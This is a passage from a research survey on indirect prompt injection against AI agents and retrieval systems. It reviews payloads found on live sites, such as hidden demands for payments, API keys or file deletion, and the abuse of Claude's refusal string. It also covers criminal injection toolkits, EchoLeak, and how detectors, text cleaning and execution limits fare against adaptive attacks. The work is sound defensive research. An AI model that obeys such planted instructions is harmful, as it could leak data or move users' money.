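The wording was repetitive, with 54 templates covering 95% of cases. The most common template is an instruction for the model to return random numbers. Payloads tuned to particular queries would probably vary much more. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection in that copy.

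Khodayari and colleagues then tested 100 different injections on 13 models, which they asked to summarise the affected pages.

| What the model received | Followed the injection | Failed with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Overall, the models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The highest rate was 8%, for small models reading plain text. Some pages were too long for the model and caused errors, so the low rates for HTML and raw responses don't necessarily indicate resistance. The plain-text rate may also be too low. Text extraction normally removes headers and comments, where many injections are, so some pages may have reached the model without their injection.

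The test doesn't show how often an assistant would come across such pages.

### Collections from security companies

Security companies have published smaller collections of more serious cases. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 post by researchers at Palo Alto Networks, describes twelve cases and a more elaborate attack on automated advertising review. In that attack, a page selling "military glasses" contains hidden instructions for an AI reviewer to approve the advertisement. The page has 24 injection attempts, disguised by methods that are labeled in its code and include invisible text, several encodings and several languages.

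The author adapted this payload to one type of task and to the filters that might block it, but not to a retriever or a model family. An advertiser doesn't need a trigger fragment, because the reviewing system has to read the page anyway. Trying many disguises also makes sense if the author doesn't know which model will read the page. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled a working ad checker.

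The other twelve cases include a demand to delete a database, a forced purchase of running shoes and a request to print "cabbage" five million times. Unit 42 classified 85.2% of the persuasion and evasion methods in its data as social engineering and 7.0% as syntax injection, the category closest to forged chat markers. One syntax injection used an invented administrator tag instead of the markers of a real model family.

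Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten more cases that the security company Forcepoint found on live sites in April 2026.

| | What the payload asks for | Where it is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A secret API key | HTML comment |
| 2 | A refusal on copyright grounds, then a poem about corn | Hidden element |
| 3 | A visit to the site's administration page | HTML comment |
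| 4 | Sending users to the site | Nearly invisible tiny text |
| 5 | Credit for the site's author, and the word "cows" | Hidden footer |
| 6 | Deletion of files | Visible text |
| 7 | A $5,000 PayPal payment | HTML comment |
| 8 | Altered output | Visually hidden paragraph |
| 9 | A refusal to respond | HTML comment |
| 10 | A donation through Stripe | Page metadata |

Sewani describes no feature of these payloads that was tuned to make the page appear in a search. The first eight also show no tuning to a model family. Site owners addressing AI crawlers probably wrote some of the payloads, although Sewani calls all the writers attackers. The fifth payload, for example, is in the footer of a personal site and promotes a named author's consulting services.

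Sewani infers from the eighth payload that several actors share a template or toolkit and use it to test which AI systems are vulnerable. The evidence for this is thin, because the post shows that text on only one site. The tenth payload is a better hint of a shared template, because it closely resembles one of Unit 42's cases, which also uses page metadata to send agents to a Stripe donation link. However, the two pages may simply have the same owner.

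Khodayari and colleagues provide stronger evidence of copying, since they found the same template on 1,018 hosts. But that template only tells the model to repeat a fixed text forever, which looks more like site operators copying a trick to annoy crawlers than organised crime.

The security companies' collections also overlap. Forcepoint and Unit 42 both list the $5,000 PayPal payload, so adding up the cases would overstate the number of separate attacks found.

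### Words that only one vendor's products recognise

Forcepoint's ninth payload contains a long string that begins with Anthropic's name. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains that Anthropic published the string so that developers could test how their software handles a refusal, though Sewani treats it as a fake internal control token. Placed anywhere in the prompt, the string reliably made Claude models stop responding. If an application kept it in the conversation history, every later turn failed too. Anthropic had patched this by May 2026.

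This is the clearest example of a payload specific to one model family, but it required no tuning because anyone could copy the string from the documentation. The string could stop Claude from answering but couldn't make it do anything else. The payload also contained a fake system tag and a plain request for a refusal, either of which might have worked on other models. A comment in the page's code labels the payload "AI funnies". Sewani reads this as an attempt to make the code look like a developer's note, though it may have been a joke.

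The string apparently did work elsewhere. *The Refusal String Attack (2026)*, a blog post apparently written by an AI agent, reports that someone put it on the agent's Wikipedia talk page, and that the agent's session then ended every time its scheduled software fetched the page. The attack needed no retrieval tuning, because the agent would read the page anyway. Frichette also refers to malware that used the string, and notes that an attacker could use it to find out whether a service runs on Claude. Knowing that could help the attacker choose which model family to tune a payload for.

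The tenth payload includes the word "ultrathink", which Sewani calls an invented keyword, but the word already had a meaning in Anthropic's coding assistant. In April 2025, Willison's *Claude Code* quoted the assistant's documentation, in which "ultrathink" triggers the largest of four reasoning allowances. *Thinking levels*, from the manual for another agent tool, OpenClaw, also attributes the word to Anthropic and compares OpenClaw's own settings with it.

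The author therefore probably had Claude Code in mind, or had picked up the word from using it. But the word controls how long the assistant thinks, not whose instructions it follows. The documentation describes it as something users type, and Sewani didn't test whether it has any effect in a web page. Extra reasoning might help the model notice the scam. The author thus seems to have paid some attention to one vendor's product, but there is no evidence that they tuned the payload to the model's behaviour.

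A few other payloads name a vendor without using any special vocabulary. Khodayari and colleagues found 38 injections, about 0.2% of their collection, in page headers named after ChatGPT or OpenAI. These were on at most six hosts. A name in a header shows which system the author hoped would read the text, but it does not show that the wording suits that system.

### Two campaigns that used search rankings

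The best evidence of tuning for retrieval comes from Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published in July 2026. In one campaign, a website posed as documentation for a Python library. The attacker had filled the page with keywords about installing the library and fixing errors, and the site ranked at the top of the search results.

One page contained hidden instructions for AI agents to fix a licence error by buying a $3 developer key. The page repeated these instructions in JSON-LD, a format that describes a page to search engines and that some agents may trust more than ordinary text. The site accepted cards or about 0.0012 ether, and gave anyone who paid in ether a fake key.

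The keywords work as a trigger fragment, but they target a web search engine rather than an embedding model. They may not have needed to work very well, because the library was fake and the attacker had set up a matching code repository, so few legitimate pages would have competed for its name. KidnapRAG also relied on a lack of competing documents in its laboratory tests.

Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments, then ran it with 26 language models in a test environment with no real money at risk. Four of the models made payments: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All four come from Meta or Google, but nothing in Zscaler's description suggests that the attacker had tuned the text to either family. Gemini 2.5 Pro also had the highest attack success rate in the Gray Swan competition, so it may be more vulnerable to prompt injection in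 general. Zscaler doesn't report how many times it ran each model, or how often an agent found the site through its own search.

The test shows that the payload can work, but not that anyone lost money. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but for larger amounts, and Zscaler suggests they may have come from earlier attacks. The site also showed its payment options to human visitors, so even a matching payment wouldn't prove that an agent had made it. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) nevertheless says that the two campaigns caused financial losses. That entry's text is AI-generated, and Zscaler's post documents no such losses.

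Zscaler linked the attacker to ten code repositories that advertised similar sites. According to SC Media, these sites asked agents for small payments on pretexts such as settling copyright disputes or downloading market analyses. One is the running-shoe site from Unit 42's collection, so the campaign had started by March.

The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The attacker put likely search terms in the page's title and metadata, and added hidden text instructing the model to rank the site first for a list of searches, such as "DeBank Login" and "Is DeBank safe?". That list is part of the attack fragment, but it could also help the page rank in an embedding search because it repeats what users would type. The campaign shows tuning for retrieval but not to a model family.

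Zscaler asked the same number of models which sites they could trust, and varied what else they received:

| Information given with the fake page | Models fooled, out of 26 |
|---|---|
| The official DeBank site | 0 |
| Other web sources, but not the official site | 1 (GPT-5.4) |
| Nothing | 1 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |

Zscaler concludes that a trusted reference site helps. This is plausible, since a model can compare the two addresses, but a fall from one failure to none is very weak evidence. Zero failures in 26 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 11%. GPT-5.4 judged the fake page correctly when given only that page and failed only when it had other sources, which suggests that chance played a part. Someone would also have to know in advance which reference site to supply.

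### Email flaws and criminal tools

Researchers have also found weaknesses in private channels that web scans don't cover. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An outsider could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering an ordinary question, the instructions could make it leak internal data without the employee clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that it had not affected any customers.

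To get the injected text retrieved, the researchers proposed a long email with sections on many common workplace subjects, so that at least one chunk would probably match whatever the employee asked. This needs no access to the embedding model. They also worded the instructions as if they were meant for the human recipient, which got the email past Microsoft's injection filter. That wording targets the filter and isn't specific to a family of language models.

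Criminals have begun to sell tools that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages containing prompt injections. Proofpoint, a security company, described four such products in *Notes from Underground*, which it published in July after watching closed criminal forums. Drawing on that report, Underhill (2026) writes in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that these services start at about $150 a month.

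One of the PDFs looks like an ordinary non-disclosure agreement but contains an instruction to send all spreadsheets to an outside address. None of the scanners on VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, flagged it. Proofpoint is unsure whether an AI agent would process the instruction, because of where it is in the file. The calendar invitations could be a more practical attack because they appear in the victim's calendar before anyone accepts them, and an assistant may then summarise them.

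Proofpoint describes no tuning to a retriever or a model family in any of these products, which mostly rely on hidden text delivered straight to the victim. It calls the techniques experimental and gives no evidence that buyers have used them successfully. Proofpoint researcher Yaniv Miron says in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) that most reporting on the subject still comes from research and speculation, not observed attacks. Underhill likewise notes in the November revision that Proofpoint had not established that exploitation was widespread.

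### Unneeded or undetected

The payloads may lack tuning because attackers haven't needed it. An advertiser's page goes straight to the reviewing system, a calendar invitation goes straight to the victim, and a page about an invented library has almost no competition. Proofpoint suspects that criminals have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well. Cost is probably not the obstacle, since Chang and colleagues tuned a trigger for as little as $0.21.

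But there is little evidence that untuned attacks succeed either. Apart from the refusal string, these sources describe almost no confirmed successes outside tests. A better explanation may be that injection hasn't yet been worth much effort. Google similarly says that, in the past, even a compromised AI system often couldn't carry out a malicious action reliably. It expects this to change as agents become more capable and attackers automate more of their work.

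The other explanation is that the scans miss tuned payloads. Google, Forcepoint, and Khodayari and colleagues all searched for stock phrases. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of injections directly override the model's task, but many of their search phrases were themselves commands to override it. The payloads that worked on GPT-5 in Hofer and colleagues' tests, such as an imitation bill, work without those phrases. A trigger fragment in fluent prose would look like ordinary content. Even gibberish could go unnoticed, because Khodayari and colleagues found that perplexity checks required too much computation to run on a billion pages. A site can also show the injection only to AI agents and give other crawlers a harmless page.

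The advertising page reported by Unit 42 shows that a heavily disguised payload can be found, but the page may have been easy to detect because it contained so many injection attempts. A single disguised instruction would be harder to notice.

For public web pages, the first explanation probably accounts for most of what researchers have found, because site owners, pranksters and people protecting their content wrote so many of the payloads. The scans could still have missed a small number of well-tuned payloads. There is less evidence about email and internal documents. Proofpoint, an email-filtering company, said in July that it hadn't seen hidden-text injections used regularly or on a large scale. But a planted message about travel costs wouldn't need hidden text if it were tuned to look like a normal answer to an employee's question.

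## Screening and cleaning retrieved text, and whether that is enough

The system can inspect or change a retrieved document's text before the language model reads it. It can normalise the text by removing hidden elements and invisible characters, classify it as safe or as an injection, or delete passages that look like instructions. Unlike retrieval-stage detectors, all three operations target the attack fragment.

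### Normalising the text

In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) tested how much of a web page's hidden text reaches an AI agent. The test used a fake council page about bin collections with six instructions for AI assistants planted in it.

| Where the instruction was | Survived text extraction |
|---|---|
| HTML comment | No |
| Description of an image | No |
| Block hidden by the page's styling | Yes |
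| White text on a white background | Yes |
| One-pixel element | Yes |
| Visible note addressed to AI assistants | Yes |

The extractor, which turns a page's code into plain text, ignored the styling, so hidden text came out like any other text. It dropped the comment and the image description only because neither counts as body text. One instruction that remained told the agent to say the £52 subscription was free.

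In September 2026, Saxton asked about the bins by three routes through a home system of AI agents. Each time, the agents gave the right price, listed the four instructions as untrusted and did not act on them. Three runs on one page are weak evidence that the agents would resist other wording, but the test does show that extracting a page's text can leave injected instructions in it.

A proper normaliser discards elements a visitor could not see. It also strips zero-width characters, which take up no space on screen, and replaces some lookalike characters with standard ones. These steps should have removed three of Saxton's four surviving instructions, but not the fourth, a visible note. Encoding chat markers as ordinary text is a related step.

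*Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, 2026) tested these steps with older open models, such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, on 6,200 pages written in the style of social media. The table shows how often the model followed the injected instruction.

| Where the instruction was | No defence | Hidden elements removed | Characters normalised | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
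| Text positioned off the screen | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Image descriptions | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| Labels for screen readers | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Zero-width characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Average | 24.9% | 13.1% | 21.3% | 4.7% |

The last column adds a rule that every sentence in the answer must cite a retrieved passage, and the system regenerates any sentence that doesn't. The better of the two cleaning results in each row averages about 10%, so cleaning probably accounts for most of the improvement and the citation rule for the rest. For screen-reader labels, neither cleaning step helped much, so the citation rule probably made most of the difference.

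Cleaning did little harm on average. When there was no attack, the two cleaning steps lowered a standard measure of ranking quality from 0.462 to 0.450 and the share of questions the system could answer by about two percentage points. Removing hidden elements added 31 milliseconds to a typical response time of about one second. Cleaning can do more harm to individual documents. Removing an image description may delete the only words that explain a chart, the standard Unicode conversion turns 10² into 102, and stripping zero-width characters damages Persian spelling.

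Visible commands in the body text made up 49% of the attacks that still worked. Another 31% used invisible or lookalike characters inside code samples, and in the remaining 20% the user's question resembled the injected task. On 2,350 real web pages, adaptive injections raised the success rate against all the defences only from 4.3% to 5.4%. However, Guo and Wei left the case of attackers who know the system's full prompt to future work.

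### Classifying text as an injection

According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), commonly used detectors combine up to three methods: handwritten patterns for known attacks, a classifier trained on labelled examples, and a search of past attacks for similar text. A classifier typically gives each text a score from 0 to 1, and the system blocks text that scores above a chosen threshold.

In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested 15 detectors on the kind of text that agents' tools return, such as calendar entries and transaction records. Liu collected benign examples by replaying the correct tool calls for tasks in AgentDojo and in τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Liu then planted injections and replayed the calls. A third test used BIPIA, a benchmark of injections in emails, tables and answers about code.

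The first two columns of figures below use each detector's default threshold. For the last three, Liu set the threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged 1% of benign texts.

| Detector | Honest AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | Caught on AgentDojo | Caught on τ-bench | Caught on BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
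| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard was the best detector on BIPIA but caught almost no attacks on AgentDojo. It also gave a score of 1.00 to a message confirming a password change. Tasks usually need several tool calls, and one false alarm can stop the whole task, so a detector that flags 29.5% of outputs would block 59.8% of tasks.

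Liu attributes the uneven results to the form of the training examples. PIGuard's published training data contains 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, but it contains most of the injections from the τ-bench test only as short prompts. When those injections appeared inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of them, compared with 55.8% of the injections it had never seen. Horizon-Labs trained its detector on documents and tool outputs with planted instructions, and Liu found no overlap between that training data and any of the three tests. An operator therefore learns more from running a detector on the system's own documents than from the detector's published score.

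Long documents are also hard to screen because a classifier can read only a limited amount of text at once. In *LongPIBench* (2026), splitting documents into larger segments generally made detectors miss more injections, while smaller segments produced more false alarms, and no detector did well on both measures.

Normalising text before screening can reduce false alarms. When Liu removed the markup from benign README files, the share that PIGuard flagged fell from 24.6% to 5.6%.

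### Why a 1% false-alarm rate is too high

Suppose 10 pages in a million are malicious, close to the eight per million that Khodayari and colleagues found in their web scan. Suppose also that a detector catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of harmless pages.

malicious pages caught = 10 × 0.99 ≈ 10

honest pages flagged = 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Only about one flagged page in 1,000 is malicious. Catching every malicious page would hardly change this, because there are so few of them. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would still leave 1,000 honest pages flagged. For half of the flagged pages to be malicious, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about one honest page in 100,000.

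Current tests are too small to show that a detector is that accurate. Horizon-Labs' detector raised no false alarms on 339 benign AgentDojo outputs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.9%.

The same arithmetic applies to detectors that watch an agent's behaviour instead of screening text. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports that one detector scored well on a standard accuracy measure but produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of runs were under attack.

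The harm from false alarms depends on what happens to flagged text. A web search can usually drop one page in a hundred without much harm because other pages give the same answer, but an office assistant that ignores one email in a hundred may miss the only message about a deadline. Having a person review every flagged page would also be impractical, since they would have to read 10,000 honest pages to find 10 malicious ones.

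### Deleting instruction-like passages

A system that can locate an injection can delete it and keep the rest of the document. *PromptArmor* (2025) does this by prompting a general-purpose language model to look for text that conflicts with the user's task and copy out any injection it finds. Software then deletes the closest match in the document, since the model's copy may differ from the original in spacing or punctuation. SONAR, the method in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026), removes individual sentences and rejoins the rest in their original order.

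*SPILLWAY* (November 2026) uses fixed rules and no model. The rules remove forged chat turns and text that addresses the agent about its task, among other things. When a rule matches a sentence addressed to the agent, it deletes everything from that point to the end of the tool's output, including any legitimate text.

Published results for deletion vary. *No More, No Less* (2026) describes Firewall, which uses a language model to clean each tool output. Firewall's developers reported that this step alone cut attack success to nearly zero on three benchmarks, including AgentDojo, while preserving most of the agent's usefulness. *Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026) compared PromptArmor with a keyword filter and a small trained classifier, using 17 types of injection and six models. PromptArmor did worst of the three, but deletion in general made models follow injections less often and kept most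 of the legitimate text.

*Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026) warns that cleaning can take a lot of resources and can damage a document's meaning. For example, a repair guide becomes dangerous if it loses the sentence about switching off the power. A model that cleans the text also has to read the injection, and Ahmed and colleagues point out that a model used for paraphrasing is itself open to injection.

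### Five defences in one test

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares five defences on agents that carry out long tasks by running commands on a computer. The full benchmark, from October 2026, covers 19 models, and attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average. For the defence test, the researchers chose 20 attacks and up to ten of the most vulnerable tasks, which raised the success rate without defences to 58.2% across five models.

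| Defence | How it works | Average attack success | Reported results by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.2% | – |
| Instructional hardening | Tells the agent to follow only the user's task, with a reminder after each step | 14.3% | Down to 1.4% for Qwen3-4B; 68.6 points lower for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
| Delimiter isolation | Marks where outside text starts and ends, and what kind of source it came from | 25.7% | Lower for all five models |
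| Input transformation | Has the agent's own model rewrite outside text as neutral facts | 41.9% | 2.5 points higher for GPT-4o-mini, 4.9 higher for Qwen2.5-14B |
| Qwen Guard | Replaces text that the classifier judges malicious | 43.8% | – |
| Llama Guard | Replaces text that the classifier judges malicious | 44.0% | – |

Instructional hardening and delimiters, which leave the text intact and tell the agent how to treat it, did best, and the three defences that rewrite or block text did worst. But the effect of the best two on ordinary tasks varied by model. Instructional hardening raised the share of user tasks completed by 42.4 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 8.6 for GPT-4o-mini, but lowered it by 16.9 for Gemma-3-12B. Delimiters lowered it by 18.3 points for Gemma-3-12B and 3.6 for GPT-4o-mini.

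The two guards are general chat-safety models that the researchers prompted to look for injections, so their results are weak evidence of how well purpose-built detectors such as Horizon-Labs' work. The comparison is also uneven because, for every model except Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the researchers ran the first three defences on only seven of the ten tasks.

### When an instruction in a document is legitimate

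Many classifiers and cleaners assume that an instruction in outside text is suspicious. For many documents, this is wrong.

A cleaner that deleted every command from retrieved text would remove most of a manual. An employee asking how to claim travel costs, for example, needs the instruction to fill in a form and send it to the finance team. Looking only for commands addressed to an AI would spare the manual, but attackers can word their commands as if for a person, as in EchoLeak. Honest authors also address AI systems. Saxton found an instruction in a vendor's documentation for any AI reading it to fetch an index file first.

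A detector can instead check whether an instruction fits the user's request. This fails when the user has asked the agent to follow someone else's instructions. In a test case from *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), a user asks an agent to open a security alert and follow its steps to unfreeze an account. The alert is a phishing email, so the harmful steps match the request. In Liu's tests, two general-purpose models that knew the user's task caught 54–78% of injections on the agent benchmarks at a 1% false-alarm rate, fewer than the best classifiers.

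A security article may quote an injection to explain it, as many of the false positives in Google's web scan did. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, trained a detector that had an F1 score above 0.98 in an ordinary test but wrongly flagged about a third of 872 harmless prompts on security-related subjects. It gave most of these mistakes very high confidence scores, so a different threshold wouldn't have fixed them. Adding 419 harmless security examples to the training data cut false alarms from 48.1% to 0.1% on similar handmade examples, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the prompts from public collections. These were prompts rather than whole articles, but an article that quotes a complete attack would probably be at least as hard to classify.

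Some planted text contains no instruction. In *Logic Hijacking of RAG*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted one document per question that describes the correct answer as the earlier position and a false answer as an official update. They tested this attack on Llama-3.1-8B, using 100 questions from each of three collections, and compared it with an ordinary injected instruction under three defences. One defence paraphrases the retrieved passages, InstructRAG makes the model explain how the passages support its answer, and ASTUTE weighs the passages against the model's internal knowledge.

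| Collection | Planted text | No defence | Paraphrasing | InstructRAG | ASTUTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | False update | 82% | 63% | 71% | 30% |
| Natural Questions | Instruction | 49% | 45% | 46% | 29% |
| HotpotQA | False update | 82% | 77% | 75% | 46% |
| HotpotQA | Instruction | 56% | 47% | 58% | 41% |
| MS MARCO | False update | 40% | 39% | 50% | 21% |
| MS MARCO | Instruction | 48% | 15% | 32% | 17% |

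Paraphrasing keeps the meaning of a passage, and the false update works through that meaning. ASTUTE did best, probably because it doesn't depend on how the text is worded. It would help less with a company's internal documents, since the model has no prior knowledge to compare them with.

Zhao and colleagues did not test their documents against an injection classifier. *Standing, Not Truth* (2026) explains that defences that look for instructions should miss such text because a false claim is not an instruction. The model treats the claim as data, as it should, and reasons correctly from a false premise.

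This kind of knowledge poisoning can also lead to harmful actions. If an email states that a supplier has a new bank account, an agent paying that supplier's invoice may send the money to the attacker. *SPILLWAY* has a rule for this claim, but no set of rules could list every false statement that might matter. Whether a passage is dangerous depends partly on who wrote it, what the user asked for and what the agent can do next, and a classifier that reads only the passage has none of that information.

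### Withholding feedback

The adaptive attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) all need feedback to score each version of a payload. Defenders can make scoring harder by hiding similarity scores, the ranking of retrieved documents and a detector's confidence. They can also limit the number of queries and avoid naming the embedding model.

Studies vary widely in how much feedback an attacker gets. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), an adaptive attacker can query the defended agent for up to ten rounds and may see the defence's explanations. Another attacker reuses pages tuned against a different agent and gets no feedback from the target.

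Attackers can often get feedback from sources other than the target system. Chang and colleagues tuned triggers through a commercial embedding service, so a victim using the same embedding model would never see those queries. Many detectors are free to download, which lets an attacker test against them privately. In Zhao and colleagues' attack, the attacker sees no scores or rankings, but asks the target six questions, refines the document on their own models, and plants it once. Without the questions, the attack still succeeded 73% of the time on Natural Questions, compared with 82% for the full method, and the difference could be due to chance.

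Relying on secrecy also conflicts with a principle that goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883, that a system should remain secure even if the attacker knows how it works. The name of an embedding model can leak through documentation or a former employee, and replacing the model takes longer than changing a password because it means embedding the whole collection again.

Nasr and colleagues' results for a defence called MELON give some idea of how much it helps to keep a defence's design secret. MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's request. If the model makes the same tool calls again, MELON treats them as caused by the retrieved text. An automated search defeated MELON 76% of the time without information about how it worked, and 95% of the time with full information.

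A query limit still slows down an attacker who knows about it, so Kerckhoffs's objection doesn't apply. Hiding a detector's reasons prevents honest users from learning why the system ignored their document. Withholding feedback is still worthwhile when it has few drawbacks, as long as the rest of the defence doesn't depend on it.

### The argument that construction defences cannot suffice

The case against relying on construction defences alone has five premises:

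1. A construction defence must judge a text before anyone knows what the model will do with it.
2. It must let nearly all honest text through, or the system becomes useless.
3. Some texts that look honest to the defence will still steer the model.
4. Attackers who can keep trying will find such texts.
5. For some actions, such as sending out customer data, a single success causes serious harm.

If these are true, a system that can take such actions also needs an execution defence, which protects it after a payload has got through.

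The base-rate example supports the second premise. The evidence for the third includes imitation bills that fooled GPT-5 in Hofer and colleagues' tests, and Zhao and colleagues' false updates. *ResumeShield* (2026) points out more generally that attackers can paraphrase around any list of known phrases, and that trained detectors have the usual weaknesses of text classifiers.

Nasr and colleagues provide most of the evidence for the fourth premise. In October 2025, they attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. They used gradients, reinforcement learning, an automated search guided by a language model, and a competition with more than 500 participants. They achieved success rates above 90% against most of the defences.

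Four of the 12 were detectors. The automated search succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Many of the successful texts didn't look harmful or openly contradict the user's request. The researchers conclude that detectors couldn't catch them without flagging many more legitimate texts, which connects the second premise to the third.

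Their results also cast doubt on the best defences in *INFUSE*. They tested two methods similar to those defences, one that marks text by source and one that repeats the user's task after outside text. AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these methods, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues did not tune their attacks to each defence, so the 14.3% for instructional hardening could rise a lot under an attack tuned to it.

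The fourth premise is still the easiest to dispute. Nasr and colleagues gave their search each detector's confidence score and assumed plenty of computing power. A stranger who plants one email in a company's mailbox gets no score and may never learn whether it worked. But people in the competition had only limited feedback, and together they succeeded in every scenario of a selected subset, compared with 69% for the automated search. Breaking 12 defences shifts the burden of proof to anyone who reports a near-zero attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks, but it doesn't prove that every future defence will fail.

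The fifth premise limits the argument's scope. An occasional injection can do little harm through a chatbot that can only answer questions about opening hours, so screening may be enough there, but an agent that can move money or read confidential files needs more than screening.

### What partial protection is worth

A defence can be worth having even if a skilled attacker can beat it. Suppose attackers plant 10,000 copies of a crude payload and 5% of them work, causing 500 incidents. A filter that removes 90% of the copies cuts this to 50, which a security team might be able to investigate. Most injections that researchers have found on public websites are crude, so filters may stop many current attacks. Nasr and colleagues also consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

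Combining defences can reduce attack success further. Ahmed and colleagues screen the user's input, tell the model to give the operator's instructions priority over retrieved text, and check the output before the user sees it. In tests on GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, the combination cut attack success from 71.4% to 11.3%, but it also wrongly flagged 4.8% of legitimate requests.

The benefit of adding filters depends on whether they miss the same texts. If two filters each miss 20% of attacks independently, only 4% get past both, but if they miss the same attacks, 20% still get through. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, an attack aimed at one detector cut its catch rate from 100% to zero, while a combination of methods caught all 20 of the same texts. On new business documents with paraphrased injections, the combination caught 22 of 30 and the original detector caught none. However, the first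 attack wasn't designed to beat the combination. When Nasr and colleagues attacked several guardrails at once, the attacks got past those too.

*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google continually updates its defences against prompt injection in products such as Gmail and Docs. Google collects new attacks from its own testers, automated tools, outside researchers and public reports. It reproduces each attack, adds it to a catalogue and generates variants, which it uses to retrain its classifiers and revise the prompts of defences built on language models. It also trains Gemini to ignore injected instructions. In urgent cases, engineers can add a rule that blocks a specific pattern, which is faster than retraining a model. Google then simulates attacks with and without each change to measure its effect, but Gavish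 does not report what share of attacks the defences catch.

This programme also includes execution defences. Some actions need the user's confirmation, and a central policy restricts which tools an agent can use in sequence. *SPILLWAY* pairs its cleaning rules with a separate limit on what the agent can do. Saxton's system is stricter. Once an agent has read a web page, separate software blocks it from writing, sending or running anything for the rest of the session. This control was never triggered in Saxton's test because the agents ignored all the planted instructions, but it doesn't depend on the model recognising the next attack.

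Defences that limit what an agent can execute also need testing. Nguyen and colleagues adapted two of them to agents that run shell commands. Progent allows only actions on a list derived from the user's task, and the other, modelled on CaMeL, restricts where data can go. Neither clearly reduced attack success on any of five models, and Progent raised the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 6.5% to 27.1%. Progent also cut the share of user tasks completed by 64–75% on three of the four models with data. The attack success rates may make both defences look worse than they are, because a language model judged whether the agent had adopted the attacker's goal and may have counted attempts that the defence blocked. The original systems could also do better than these adaptations.
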